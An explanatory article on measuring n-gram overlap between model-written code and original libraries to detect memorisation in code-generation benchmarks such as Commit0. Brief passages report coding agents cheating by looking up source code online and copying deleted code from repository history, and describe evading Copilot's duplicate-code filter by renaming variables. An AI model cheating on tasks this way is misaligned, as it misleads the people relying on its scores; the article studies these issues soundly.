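# Using n-gram overlap to tell memorised code from new code in code-generation benchmarks

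## Why benchmarks built from public code can be passed from memory

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks, with a grading method, that researchers use to measure how well language models write software. Researchers build many of these benchmarks by taking a program or library that anyone can download, removing the code, and having a model write it again. This way they don't have to invent large tasks, and they know each task has a solution. But the model's training data may have included that solution, in which case part of the model's score measures memory.

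One check for this is to count the short sequences that occur in both the model's code and the original. A token is the smallest unit into which the comparison splits code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The Python line `return self.data[key]` has seven tokens and, with n set to three, five n-grams, starting with `return self .` and `self . data`. N-gram overlap is the share of the n-grams in one piece of code that also occur in another.

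### Removing the code and grading the replacement

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *Commit0* from 54 Python libraries, which they chose from generally popular ones and from the most downloaded packages in Python's public index. Their software emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private functions, leaving a skeleton of function names, arguments and short descriptions. The model receives the skeleton, the library's documentation, and its unit tests, which are small programs that call a function with a known input and check the result. It fills in the functions and may run the tests and revise its code. The removed human-written code is the reference implementation.

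The grade is a pass rate, but studies differ in what they count. Commit0's pass rate is the share of unit tests that the generated code passes. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counts whole tasks. It gives the model a written specification and an empty folder, and a task is solved only if the finished software passes every hidden test. Its headline figure, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, which ranged from 11.7% to 67.7% across 13 models. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a compiled program that it can run but cannot read, along with the program's documentation, and asks for source code that behaves the same way.

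All three teams try to stop the model from looking up the original code. Zhao and colleagues block the source repositories but allow general web searches, while the other two teams cut the network connection. The precaution is sensible. When Yang and colleagues restored internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks as cheating for three of the four models tested, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. These rates are rough because the judges often disagreed with one another. But cutting the network does not remove whatever the model retained from training.

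The tests don't prevent this either, because they check only what the code does. If the task is a cache that discards the least recently used item when it fills up, a test might create a cache with room for two items, insert three, and check that the right one has gone. Any code that behaves this way passes, whether the model designed it or copied it. Good practice in testing whether software works makes the tests even less informative about where the code came from. Ding and colleagues wrote new tests that check only observable behaviour, so that a model could organise its code in any way, and ProgramBench's tests accept a solution in a different programming language.

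A model can even recall details that a task leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning and guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1.

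### Why the original is probably in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. Contamination is a reasonable default assumption for benchmarks built from code on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. *The Stack v3*, an open collection of code for training models, draws on 224 million GitHub repositories and holds more than 110 terabytes.

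Developers filter such collections before training, but their filters tend to keep the repositories that benchmark makers choose, because both groups want mature, well-tested projects. The training corpus in *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes public GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars, which users give to bookmark a project and show approval. Half of the repositories behind E2E-SWE have at least 776 stars and nine in ten have at least 130, while the least popular one in ProgramBench has 202.

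The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Anthropic (2026), in its published summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, states that its crawlers may reach most forms of publicly available online data and that they collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI notes that many model providers train on the repositories from which SWE-bench takes its problems. Benchmark makers can try to reduce contamination through their choice of licence. The tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026) come from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who redistributes the code to keep it open, because makers of proprietary models are expected to avoid such code. *SWE Atlas* concedes that this makes contamination unlikely but does not rule it out. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) also acknowledges that contamination remains possible, even though its makers rewrote the task descriptions and withheld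 the target code.

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular code because it was trained on that code, whereas contamination is a property of the training data. One can occur without the other having much effect. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, who may not learn the answers by heart but will do better than students who never saw them.

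OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task, over up to 15 turns, to try to draw out details of the original fix. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced either the fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This is strong evidence that the models could recall this material, but finding out whether they did so when solving the tasks normally requires looking at the code they wrote.

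### From verbatim recall to new code

Models can produce passing code in more ways than the two Zhao and colleagues describe, which are recalling the libraries from memory and reasoning about the specification and the tests. For cachetools, a Commit0 library devoted to caches, a model could reproduce the original file token for token. It could write a series of short, nearly identical methods that match the original because most Python programmers would write them that way. It could use the standard technique it learned in training (a lookup table plus a record of the order of use) but write the code with its own names and structure. Or it could derive from the specification a method that was not in its training data. Any of these could pass the tests, and real code will often mix them within a single file.

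Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, give a way of dividing up the part of this range where the text comes out identical. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public, so that they could check a model's output against it. Their criterion for memorisation is strict. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, the model must produce the next 32 exactly. (Tokens here are the model's own units, which are often fragments of words.) They then sorted the passages that met the criterion into three groups:

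- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data. One example is a C# snippet that raises an error when a subscription ID is missing, which occurs 227 times.
- Reconstruction covers passages that repeat or count upwards in a predictable way, such as a run of definitions for `XMM3`, `XMM4` and `XMM5` with the values 28, 29 and 30.
- Recollection covers everything else: passages with few copies and no simple pattern, which the model reproduces all the same.

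The largest model memorised about 1.57 million passages through recitation, 250,000 through recollection and 55,000 through reconstruction. These totals include ordinary prose, but the models memorised a greater proportion of code than of prose in every group. The effect of model size is more worrying for benchmarks, because recitation grew about fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, while recollection grew more than thirteenfold. A library with few copies on the web is therefore less protected from a large model than one might hope. Pythia is small and old by current standards, however, so these numbers don't give exact rates for today's models.

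Reconstruction causes trouble for any test that relies on matching text. As Prashanth and colleagues point out, a model can complete a predictable sequence perfectly even if that sequence never appeared in its training data. Their 32-token criterion counts this as memorisation, but much of it would not qualify under a definition that requires training on that particular code to be the cause. Reconstruction is also hard to separate from recollection in practice. One of their examples of recollected code is a function called `mode_custom_5` that returns item 5 of a list, followed by `mode_custom_6`, which returns item 6. Most people would call that a pattern, but the paper's rules for spotting patterns missed it, and the paper acknowledges that recollected code consists largely of templates of this kind.

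Their taxonomy covers only code whose text matches the original, so it leaves out both remembered algorithms written in fresh code and new solutions. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues required models to write each program in a different language from the original, expecting this to prevent them from regurgitating the reference code. Scores fell for two Claude Opus models, rose for all three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. Whatever the reason for these mixed results, changing the language removes most of the shared text but leaves a remembered algorithm as useful as before.

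### What low overlap leaves open

N-gram overlap measures shared text. High overlap suggests that the model recalled the reference verbatim or reconstructed it. When overlap is low, the model probably did not copy the reference at length, but it may still have remembered how the reference works. The measurement does not detect reasoning. People infer reasoning from the absence of a match, sometimes with too much confidence.

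*SWE Atlas* checks for memorisation fairly carefully. It compares successful solutions to refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does) with the original human changes, using Jaccard similarity, which here is the number of added lines that both versions contain divided by the number of distinct added lines in either. The averages were 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. *SWE Atlas* concludes that the models generated their solutions independently, but grants that this does not prove the absence of memorisation. These averages are evidence against wholesale copying, but they are less reassuring than they look, because if two changes are the same length, a similarity of 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines in each also appear in the other. Some of that agreement must come from the instructions, which can prescribe file paths and function names, but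 the similarity score alone is not enough to determine how much.

A low score on a debugging benchmark is weak evidence that a model was reasoning, because the model could have memorised the fixes for some of the bugs and been unable to repair the others. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on automatic debugging, nevertheless argues from such a score. It reports that the best system repaired 32.5% of the bugs in its tests on an established benchmark, and concludes that the models must have been reasoning because models with memorised solutions would have repaired nearly all of them. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, rightly cautions that code may draw on memorised code even if it does not match the original verbatim.

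### Corpus overlap and output overlap

"Overlap" can also mean the material shared between a benchmark and a training corpus. Model developers often check for it before training so they can remove test material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) excludes the repositories used in SWE-bench, their forks (copies under other accounts), and any file that contains solutions to three other benchmarks. *MindForge* (2026) compared the 562 repositories behind its training tasks with those behind several benchmarks and found five in common, which affected 17 test tasks.

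Corpus overlap is evidence about whether the model could have seen the code, while output overlap, which compares the model's code with the reference implementation, is evidence about whether the model reproduced it. Either kind of overlap can occur without the other. The training tasks in MindForge supplied compiled programs without their source code, so a shared repository did not mean that those tasks had exposed the solution. A model can also match a reference that no search of the corpus finds, because the code follows a common pattern or because the corpus contains a copy under another name.

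Measuring corpus overlap requires the training data, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries for usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A+, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each get a D+. According to the lab's evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so no one could use the summary to search for a particular library.

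Output overlap needs only the model's code and the original repository, so researchers can measure it for closed models as well as open ones. Zhao and colleagues measured it function by function, and Ding and colleagues measured it for whole repositories. Without the training data, however, contamination remains an assumption based on indirect evidence, such as a project's popularity.

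## How n-gram overlap between two pieces of code is computed

To compare generated code with its reference implementation, a program cleans both texts, splits them into tokens, lists the n-grams in each, counts those that occur in both, and divides that count by a total. Each step involves a choice, and two reasonable sets of choices can give very different percentages for the same pair of files.

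### From source text to n-grams

Cleaning mostly means deciding what to do with comments and docstrings, which are the descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Neither affects what the code does. If a model recalls a function without its comments, any n-gram that includes part of a comment in the original won't match. But two programmers who write the same loop will rarely describe it in the same words, so a matching comment is better evidence of recall than a matching loop. Docstrings need more care because some benchmarks supply them. Commit0 leaves them in the skeleton, so a match there shows only that the model kept what it was given. I'm inclined to trust a score computed without comments or docstrings, with matching comments reported separately.

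Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested how cleaning code affects similarity scores for pairs of Java programs, some plagiarised and others written independently for the same task. They removed comments, surplus whitespace and import lines, which shortened the programs by 12% to 20% on average. They measured how often each score ranked a plagiarised pair above an independent one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For BLEU, an n-gram score explained below, cleaning raised this figure from 0.66 to 0.72 on introductory exercises but lowered it by less than 0.01 on contest programs. Most of the other scores they tested improved overall.

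The next step is to split the code into tokens. A code-aware tokeniser follows the grammar of the programming language, so `max_size` and `+=` are each one token. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, instead count a language model's own tokens, and one of their examples of a phrase with ten or more tokens is the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious". These tokens can be fragments of words, so ten of them can cover much less code than ten code-aware tokens. Ding and colleagues use a code-aware tokeniser that is independent of any model, so a given file yields the same tokens whichever model wrote it. One drawback is that code-aware tokenisers usually treat a string as a single token, so a thirty-word error message that a model recalls exactly counts as only one matching token.

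The program then takes tokens 1 to n, tokens 2 to n + 1, and so on to the end. A piece of L tokens has L − n + 1 of these windows. A piece with fewer than n tokens has none, so a study that uses 10-grams must leave out functions shorter than 10 tokens or give them a score by convention. The window should move one token at a time. If it moved n tokens at a time in both texts, one extra token at the start of the output would misalign every later window with the original, and an otherwise perfect copy would score close to zero.

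The comparison also needs boundaries that windows cannot cross. Ding and colleagues extract windows within each file, so no window spans two files. Comparing function by function, as Zhao and colleagues did, also removes windows that span two functions. Ten function bodies of 12 tokens each contain 30 windows of 10 tokens if the program treats them separately, and 111 if it joins them end to end. The extra 81 windows each span two functions, so they depend on the order of the functions.

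### Counting matches and dividing

Suppose the line `self.count += 1`, which is a single 5-gram, occurs once in the reference and twenty times in the output. Counting every occurrence in the output would give twenty matches for one line of original code. The usual remedy is to cap repeats at their number in the reference. If an n-gram w occurs g(w) times in the generated code and r(w) times in the reference, it contributes the smaller of the two numbers, and the total number of matches is

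M = Σ min(g(w), r(w)),

where the sum runs over all distinct n-grams. Let G be the number of n-grams in the generated code and R the number in the reference, with repeats included. Then:

- Containment = M / G. This is the share of the generated code's n-grams that also occur in the reference.
- Coverage of the reference = M / R. This is the share of the reference's n-grams that the model reproduced.
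- Jaccard similarity = M / (G + R − M). This applies to n-grams the ratio that *SWE Atlas* computed for lines of code.

Ding and colleagues use containment with 12-grams. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, also use containment, though they call it 5-gram overlap. They divide by the number of generated 5-grams and cap repeats in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report a 10-gram overlap without stating the denominator or the tokeniser.

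Containment and coverage are equal when the two texts have the same number of n-grams, but they can differ widely when one text is much longer. The made-up cases below all use a reference with 1,000 n-grams.

| Generated code | G | M | Containment | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, mostly copied | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Same length, mostly new | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
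| Long, with most of the original inside it | 4,000 | 900 | 23% | 90% | 22% |

Coverage is the same in the first two cases, although the model copied nearly everything it wrote in one and hardly anything in the other. Jaccard similarity differs only slightly between them because it can never exceed the smaller of containment and coverage. In E2E-SWE, models generally wrote far fewer lines than the reference repositories contain, which limits how high coverage and Jaccard similarity can go even if every line is a copy.

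Containment is therefore the natural measure of how much of a model's code could have come from memory. However, it can be low even when the model copied most of the original, as in the last row, where the model reproduced 90% of the original and then added a lot of other code. Reporting coverage as well would expose this case.

### A worked example

This function body limits a number `x` to the range from `lo` to `hi`:

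`return max(lo, min(x, hi))`

It has 12 tokens: `return`, `max`, `(`, `lo`, `,`, `min`, `(`, `x`, `,`, `hi`, `)` and `)`. That makes eight 5-grams and three 10-grams.

Suppose a model writes the same line with `value` in place of `x`. The renamed variable is the eighth token. The five 5-grams that start at tokens 4 to 8 all include it, so they no longer match. The other three still do:

- `return max ( lo ,`
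- `max ( lo , min`
- `( lo , min (`

Containment is 3/8, or 37.5%. Coverage is the same because the two lines have equal length, and Jaccard similarity is 3/13, or 23%. Although the model changed only one name and the code does the same thing as before, all three measures are zero with 10-grams, because every 10-gram includes that name, the eighth token.

Suppose the model writes `return min(hi, max(x, lo))`, which gives the same result as the original whenever `lo` is at most `hi`. (Otherwise the original returns `lo` and the rewrite returns `hi`.) The rewrite has the same 12 tokens as the original in a different order, but the two share no 5-gram. The table gives containment for both versions as n grows.

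| n | `x` renamed | Rewritten with `min` outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/12 (92%) | 12/12 (100%) |
| 2 | 9/11 (82%) | 5/11 (45%) |
| 3 | 7/10 (70%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| 4 | 5/9 (56%) | 0/9 |
| 5 | 3/8 (37.5%) | 0/8 |
| 10 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

With single tokens (n = 1), the rewrite overlaps more with the original than the renamed copy does. The measure clearly separates the two at n = 5 but does not distinguish them at n = 10.

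### Choosing n

Short windows match common idioms. Two otherwise unrelated Python programs can easily share the five-token fragment `for i in range(`. Longer windows make such matches rarer but don't eliminate them. For example, `super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)`, a standard line that passes arguments on to a parent class, has 12 tokens.

Longer n-grams are more sensitive to small edits. Changing one token in the middle of a long passage alters all n of the n-grams that contain it, so changing every nth token is enough to reduce containment to zero. If each token has an independent probability e of being different, an n-gram stays unchanged with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When 5% of tokens differ, 77% of 5-grams stay unchanged, but only 28% of 25-grams do.

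Ippolito and colleagues explain why they chose n = 10 for a different purpose, a program called MemFree that stops a language model from repeating its training data word for word. Whenever the model's next token would complete a 10-gram on a stored list from the training data, MemFree makes it choose another token. If n is too small, the program blocks common words and phrases that are not novel enough to count as memorised, and if n is too large, it lets through shorter passages that are. They chose ten because, in their "qualitative experience", it did not block many common phrases, and to limit the size of the list. They did not try to optimise n, partly because it is unclear what to optimise.

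Even at n = 10, ordinary text produces matches. Ippolito and colleagues checked human-written summaries of US bills against their list and found at least one listed 10-gram in 89% of them. But only 3% of the 10-grams in the summaries were on the list, and about one percentage point of that was false matches caused by compressing the list. The matches they give as examples are names of statutes, such as the Federal Meat Inspection Act. A single 10-gram match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, much weaker than a high share of matches.

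This reasoning applies only roughly to coding benchmarks. MemFree's list came from an 800-gigabyte collection of text, where common phrases are bound to appear. A benchmark study compares a function or repository with a single original. A smaller reference produces fewer chance matches, so a shorter window may be enough for single functions. Matching ten code-aware tokens is also a stricter requirement than matching ten word fragments.

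Settings vary widely. *ReproBAIT* measures the share of tokens in the agent's final workspace that lie inside an exact match of at least 25 consecutive tokens, rather than counting windows. The last two columns of the table below give calculated values for a long copied file in which each token has an independent 5% or 10% chance of being different.

| Study | What must match | Divided by | Score with 5% changed | Score with 10% changed |
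|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 5-grams | generated 5-grams | 77% | 59% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10-grams | not stated | 60% | 35% |
| Ding and colleagues | 12-grams | generated 12-grams | 54% | 28% |
| *ReproBAIT* | runs of at least 25 tokens | generated tokens | 61% | 24% |

With light editing, the 25-token rule is about as tolerant as 10-grams, although it sounds by far the strictest, because it counts tokens instead of windows. If a copied passage of 100 tokens differs only in the fiftieth, the other 99 all lie inside long enough runs to count, but only 51 of the 76 possible 25-grams match. The rule is much stricter on short pieces of code. The 12-token function above counts only if the code around it matches too.

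Real edits are not independent. The score will be higher than these figures if a model rewrites one block and copies the rest, and probably lower if it renames a variable that appears on every line.

### Variants and the errors they reduce

Other measures of textual similarity handle edits and idioms differently. A third line of code, `return gcd(a, pow(b, c))`, helps to compare them. It has the same layout as the worked example but computes something unrelated, the greatest common divisor of `a` and a power of `b`. The table compares all three lines with the original.

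| Measure | `x` renamed | Rewritten | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram containment | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit similarity, by token | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Longest common run | 7 tokens | 3 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 5-gram containment, all names replaced | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-gram containment, only variable names replaced | 100% | 25% | 25% |

BLEU comes from machine translation. As Ebrahim and Joy set out, it combines the capped containment for several values of n, usually 1 to 4, by taking their geometric mean:

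BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is containment computed with n-grams. BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − reference length / output length) if it is shorter. For the renamed line, BLEU is the fourth root of 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9, or 0.73. Including short n-grams makes the score less sensitive to a single edit. But the formula multiplies the four values, so a text that shares no 4-gram with the reference, such as the rewrite, scores zero.

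The brevity penalty makes BLEU a poor detector of partial copying. An exact copy of the first half of a file scores 0.37, and an exact copy of the first tenth scores about 0.0001. Containment is 100% in both cases.

Ippolito and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing passages of similar length. They count a passage as approximately memorised if its BLEU score against the true continuation is above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. In the worst case, this definition found twice as many memorised passages as exact matching. They report that every example they inspected above the threshold was unambiguous and that some below it were memorised too, but caution that a human judge might not agree with every case. The renamed line, at 0.73, would just miss the threshold.

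Edit similarity is based on the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. This number is divided by the length of the longer text, and the result is subtracted from 1. (The formula in Ippolito et al. leaves out the subtraction, so as written it gives a distance.) Scattered edits lower the similarity only slightly, since renaming `x` changes one token in twelve. However, unrelated code can also score high. The unrelated line scores 0.58 because it has `return`, the brackets and the commas in the same places, which is not far below the genuine rewrite's 0.67. If a model copies a file but reorders its functions, edit similarity can fall sharply, while n-gram containment loses only the windows at the joins.

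The similarity score also depends on whether the program counts tokens or characters. Ippolito and colleagues count characters, so changes involving long names lower the similarity more. Changing `x` to `value` in a line of 30 characters takes five character edits, which gives a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.92 when counting tokens.

These measures can give the same model output very different scores, so a threshold chosen for one is no use for another. In an example from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), one generated function passed the execution test and scored 0.23 on BLEU but 0.68 on edit similarity. A second model's attempt failed the test and scored 0.01 on BLEU and 0.25 on edit similarity.

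The longest common run is the longest unbroken sequence of tokens that both texts contain. It reduces false alarms from idioms, because ten common phrases scattered through a file do not add up to one long match. But a single edit in the middle of a copied passage can halve the score. The plagiarism detector JPlag searches for many runs instead of only the longest. In Ebrahim and Joy's tests, it ranked plagiarised programs above independent ones 96% of the time when the plagiarist had only renamed things, but only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, when the plagiarist had rewritten the decision logic.

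Identifier normalisation handles renaming by replacing names with a placeholder before the program lists the n-grams. Ippolito and colleagues showed that renaming can hide copied code from a filter. They tested GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the function with French names, and the filter did not block it.

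Normalisation would catch the renamed copy, but it also creates false matches. If every name becomes the same placeholder, all three lines in the table become identical to the original, including the unrelated one. A more cautious method replaces only variable names and keeps function names such as `max` and `gcd`. The renamed copy then still scores 100%, while the unrelated line falls to 25%.

Eghbali and Pradel's *CrystalBLEU* (2022) instead addresses idioms. Unrelated programs may share many n-grams because programming languages have verbose syntax and programmers follow conventions. CrystalBLEU therefore counts all the sequences of one to four tokens in a large body of code and ignores the 500 most frequent ones when it computes BLEU. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) explains that it removes these n-grams from both the matches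 and the total. If it removed them only from the matches, even a perfect copy would get a low score if it contained a lot of routine syntax.

Eghbali and Pradel found that CrystalBLEU distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant for code. Ebrahim and Joy also found that CrystalBLEU did better than BLEU. After cleaning, BLEU did almost as well on renamed programs, scoring 0.97 to CrystalBLEU's 0.99, but on programs whose functions the plagiarist had merged, split or otherwise reorganised, BLEU scored 0.71 and CrystalBLEU 0.83. These tests covered human plagiarism in Java, so the numbers may not apply to model output. The comparison is still relevant because the independent programs solved the same tasks as the plagiarised ones, much as a model and the original author write code for the same specification.

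The number of n-grams to discard is a judgement call. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which uses CrystalBLEU to grade generated driving scenarios, discards 500, as CrystalBLEU's creators recommend, and gives a workable range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* discards only 50. A discard list drawn from the reference library itself would remove some of the library's characteristic phrases, which are the ones worth detecting. The standard list stops at four tokens, so a study that uses 10-grams would need to compile its own.

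MemFree selects n-grams in almost the opposite way. Ippolito and colleagues store only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise duplicated text. Each approach suits its purpose, because a model may well have memorised a sequence that occurs in thousands of programs, but finding that sequence in its output is poor evidence that the model recalled one particular library.

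## Commit0's comparison of generated functions with the original library

The function-by-function version of the test comes from Commit0, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2024. Their analysis of memorisation consists of one figure and a brief discussion, but it is worth examining because the benchmark's design solves a problem that makes such comparisons difficult elsewhere.

### Pairing each function with its original

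Commit0's skeleton fixes the signature (the name and arguments) of every public function, so each one the model writes can be matched with its original. Without a skeleton, two programmers who write the same library from a description will usually divide the work into different functions, and anyone comparing the results has to guess which functions correspond. If the skeleton contains an empty method `pop(self, key, default=None)` in a class called `Cache`, the model has to fill in that method, and the natural comparison is with the human-written body that Zhao and colleagues removed from the same place. The unit tests call functions by these names, so a model that renames them will fail.

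This comparison works only for public functions. Python programmers start a function's name with an underscore to mark it as private, meaning that only the library itself should call it. Commit0 deletes private functions entirely, so the model writes whatever helpers it needs, and these have no fixed counterpart in the original. The comparison can therefore miss some memorised code. For example, if the original `pop` uses a private helper for most of its work, a model might reproduce the helper's memorised code directly in `pop`, where it would match almost nothing in the original `pop`.

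The deleted names could also provide better evidence of memorisation than an ordinary match. If the original calls a helper named `_evict_oldest_item`, no test mentions that name, and the model writes a helper with the same name, it has either recalled the name or made a lucky guess. The same applies to the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 mentioned without seeing it in the task. A ten-token match that includes such a name is much stronger evidence than one made up of brackets and common keywords.

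Signatures, like docstrings, should stay out of the count because the skeleton supplies them. The line `def pop(self, key, default=None):` has 12 tokens. If the body also has 12 tokens, the signature and body together contain fifteen 10-grams, three of which lie entirely within the signature. The function would then score at least 20% even if the model wrote a completely new body.

### Reproduced functions and different ones

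Zhao and colleagues took public functions written by Claude, calculated the 10-gram overlap of each with its original, and plotted the results in order of function length. Claude had either reproduced the original in full or written something clearly different. It reproduced short functions more often than long ones, but this may not be due to memory, since there are fewer sensible ways to write a short function. The paper does not state whether the functions came from all 54 libraries or only an easier subset, which may have a different mix of short and long functions.

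Commit0 does not state its denominator or tokeniser, but these matter less because the functions split into two groups. A complete copy scores 100% and an unrelated function close to zero with any choice of denominator. The choice would matter most for functions with intermediate scores, and there were few of them.

The group of "different" functions probably contains some recalled code too. Renaming a single variable in a short function can reduce 10-gram overlap from 100% to zero, as in the earlier one-line example, but the same edit in a long function would leave most 10-grams intact. A low score is therefore better evidence against verbatim recall for long functions than for short ones.

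Researchers also use 10-grams to measure overlap between benchmarks and training data. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in which models write programs together with proofs that they are correct, compared its reference solutions with The Stack, a training collection of about 550 million code files. It found no shared 10-gram, using what it describes as a standard method for removing test material from training data. The same search would be of little use for Commit0, because its libraries are popular and public and would almost certainly turn up in the collection.

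### The argument from low pass rates

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the low pass rates that memorisation was not a major factor in their results. The pass rate was about 6% across all 54 libraries. On Commit0-Lite, an easier subset of 16 libraries, the best result was 29.3%. (The paper's introduction and detailed counts give 26%.) These figures are averages over libraries, so a library with fifty tests counts as much as one with thousands.

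This argument is partly sound. A model that had memorised a library could reproduce it and pass nearly all of its tests. The models of 2024 passed far fewer, so whatever they remembered was not enough to rebuild the libraries. Because the score on the full benchmark was so low, memory could have added at most about six percentage points to it.

But the tests that did pass could all have passed because of memory. A model that recalled every function those tests run could score 6%, and so could a model that worked out every function from the documentation. So "not a major factor" is right if it means that memory added few points to the score, but the evidence does not show that memory explains only a small share of the score. Anyone using Commit0 to compare models needs to know that share. If one model scores 6% and another 3%, the entire gap could come from the first having memorised more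 short functions.

A low pass rate doesn't show that a model rarely recalled individual functions, because a test usually runs several functions and passes only if all of them work. If a model recalls three quarters of a library's functions perfectly and gets the rest wrong, and each test runs ten functions, it will pass about 6% of the tests (0.75¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, and a single mistake that stops Python from loading the library makes every test fail, including tests of functions that the model copied exactly.

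Pass rates also depend heavily on the agent, the software that lets a model edit files, run tests and try again. In the Commit0 paper, an agent called OpenHands reached 42.95% on the easier subset and 15.25% on all libraries, well above the results the argument relies on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* because they kept the model the same. Several copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a library together under a manager. On jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text from templates, the team passed no tests with a limit of two workers, 47.7% with four and 66.5% with eight. What the model remembered from training was the same each time. If the experiment had stopped at two workers, anyone using the argument from low accuracy would have concluded, without good reason, that Claude remembered nothing useful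 about jinja.

Results for individual libraries also vary too much for an average to rule out memorisation. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone on the same subset. The model passed every test for cachetools and for deprecated, a small library that marks old functions as out of date, but none for jinja or babel. It used all 100 of its allowed steps on babel. A model could have memorised a small library completely and still have a modest average, because large libraries take more steps to write, even from memory.

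The overlap figure is better evidence for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion than the pass rate. Claude reproduced long functions less often than short ones, so it probably did not write the harder parts of these libraries from memory. It is still unclear whether it wrote the short functions that way.

### Two missing comparisons

To find out whether the passes came from memory, researchers would need to split the pass rate by overlap. They could use standard tools to record which functions each test runs, then compare tests that run only reproduced functions with tests that run only functions that differ from the original. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Ding and colleagues later compared results by overlap for whole repositories.

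Short functions are easier to write and more likely to match the original, so reproduced functions would probably pass their tests more often than others even if memory played no part. A fairer comparison would use reproduced and other functions of similar length and difficulty. If the reproduced functions still passed more often, memory would be a more plausible explanation, though a model may also match the original because there is one obviously correct way to write the function.

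Solving that problem requires control code, meaning comparable code that the model is unlikely to have memorised, and the Commit0 analysis has none. Suppose Claude had reproduced 40% of the short functions in Commit0. If it also reproduced 35% of the short functions in a set of new libraries, memory would explain only about five of the 40 percentage points, but if it reproduced 5% of them, memory would explain most of the matches. The Commit0 figure alone can't show which case applies.

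Matching code may also have been copied during the task rather than recalled from training. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that in the version of Commit0 used for a public leaderboard, the repositories still contained their full history, so agents could look up the deleted code and copy it. When the organisers removed the history and reran the models, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, which would correspond to eight and three of the 16 libraries. Overlap alone cannot distinguish such copying from recall, so a study also needs a record of what the agent did.

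### Commit0 scores in 2026

All the models in the original analysis date from 2024, and scores have risen a lot since then. The table gives results for the easier subset. The last column pools all tests, so large libraries carry more weight.

| Source | Model or agent | Average over libraries | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | best result in the main experiments | 29.3% | not given |
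| Zhao and colleagues | OpenHands | 42.95% | not given |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, alone | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, alone | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 Plus, alone | 75.3% | 34.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to eight workers | 87.1% | 69.7% |

The gap between the two columns is widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, which did well on many small libraries and badly on a few large ones with thousands of tests. An average over libraries gives small libraries the most weight relative to their size, and these are the ones a model could most easily have memorised in full.

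Current leaderboards are less useful for this purpose. The OpenHands Index combines Commit0 with four other benchmarks, and its June 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face lists only the combined averages. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest average, 71.88. Michelini and Neubig report in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models were the strongest on the part that uses Commit0.

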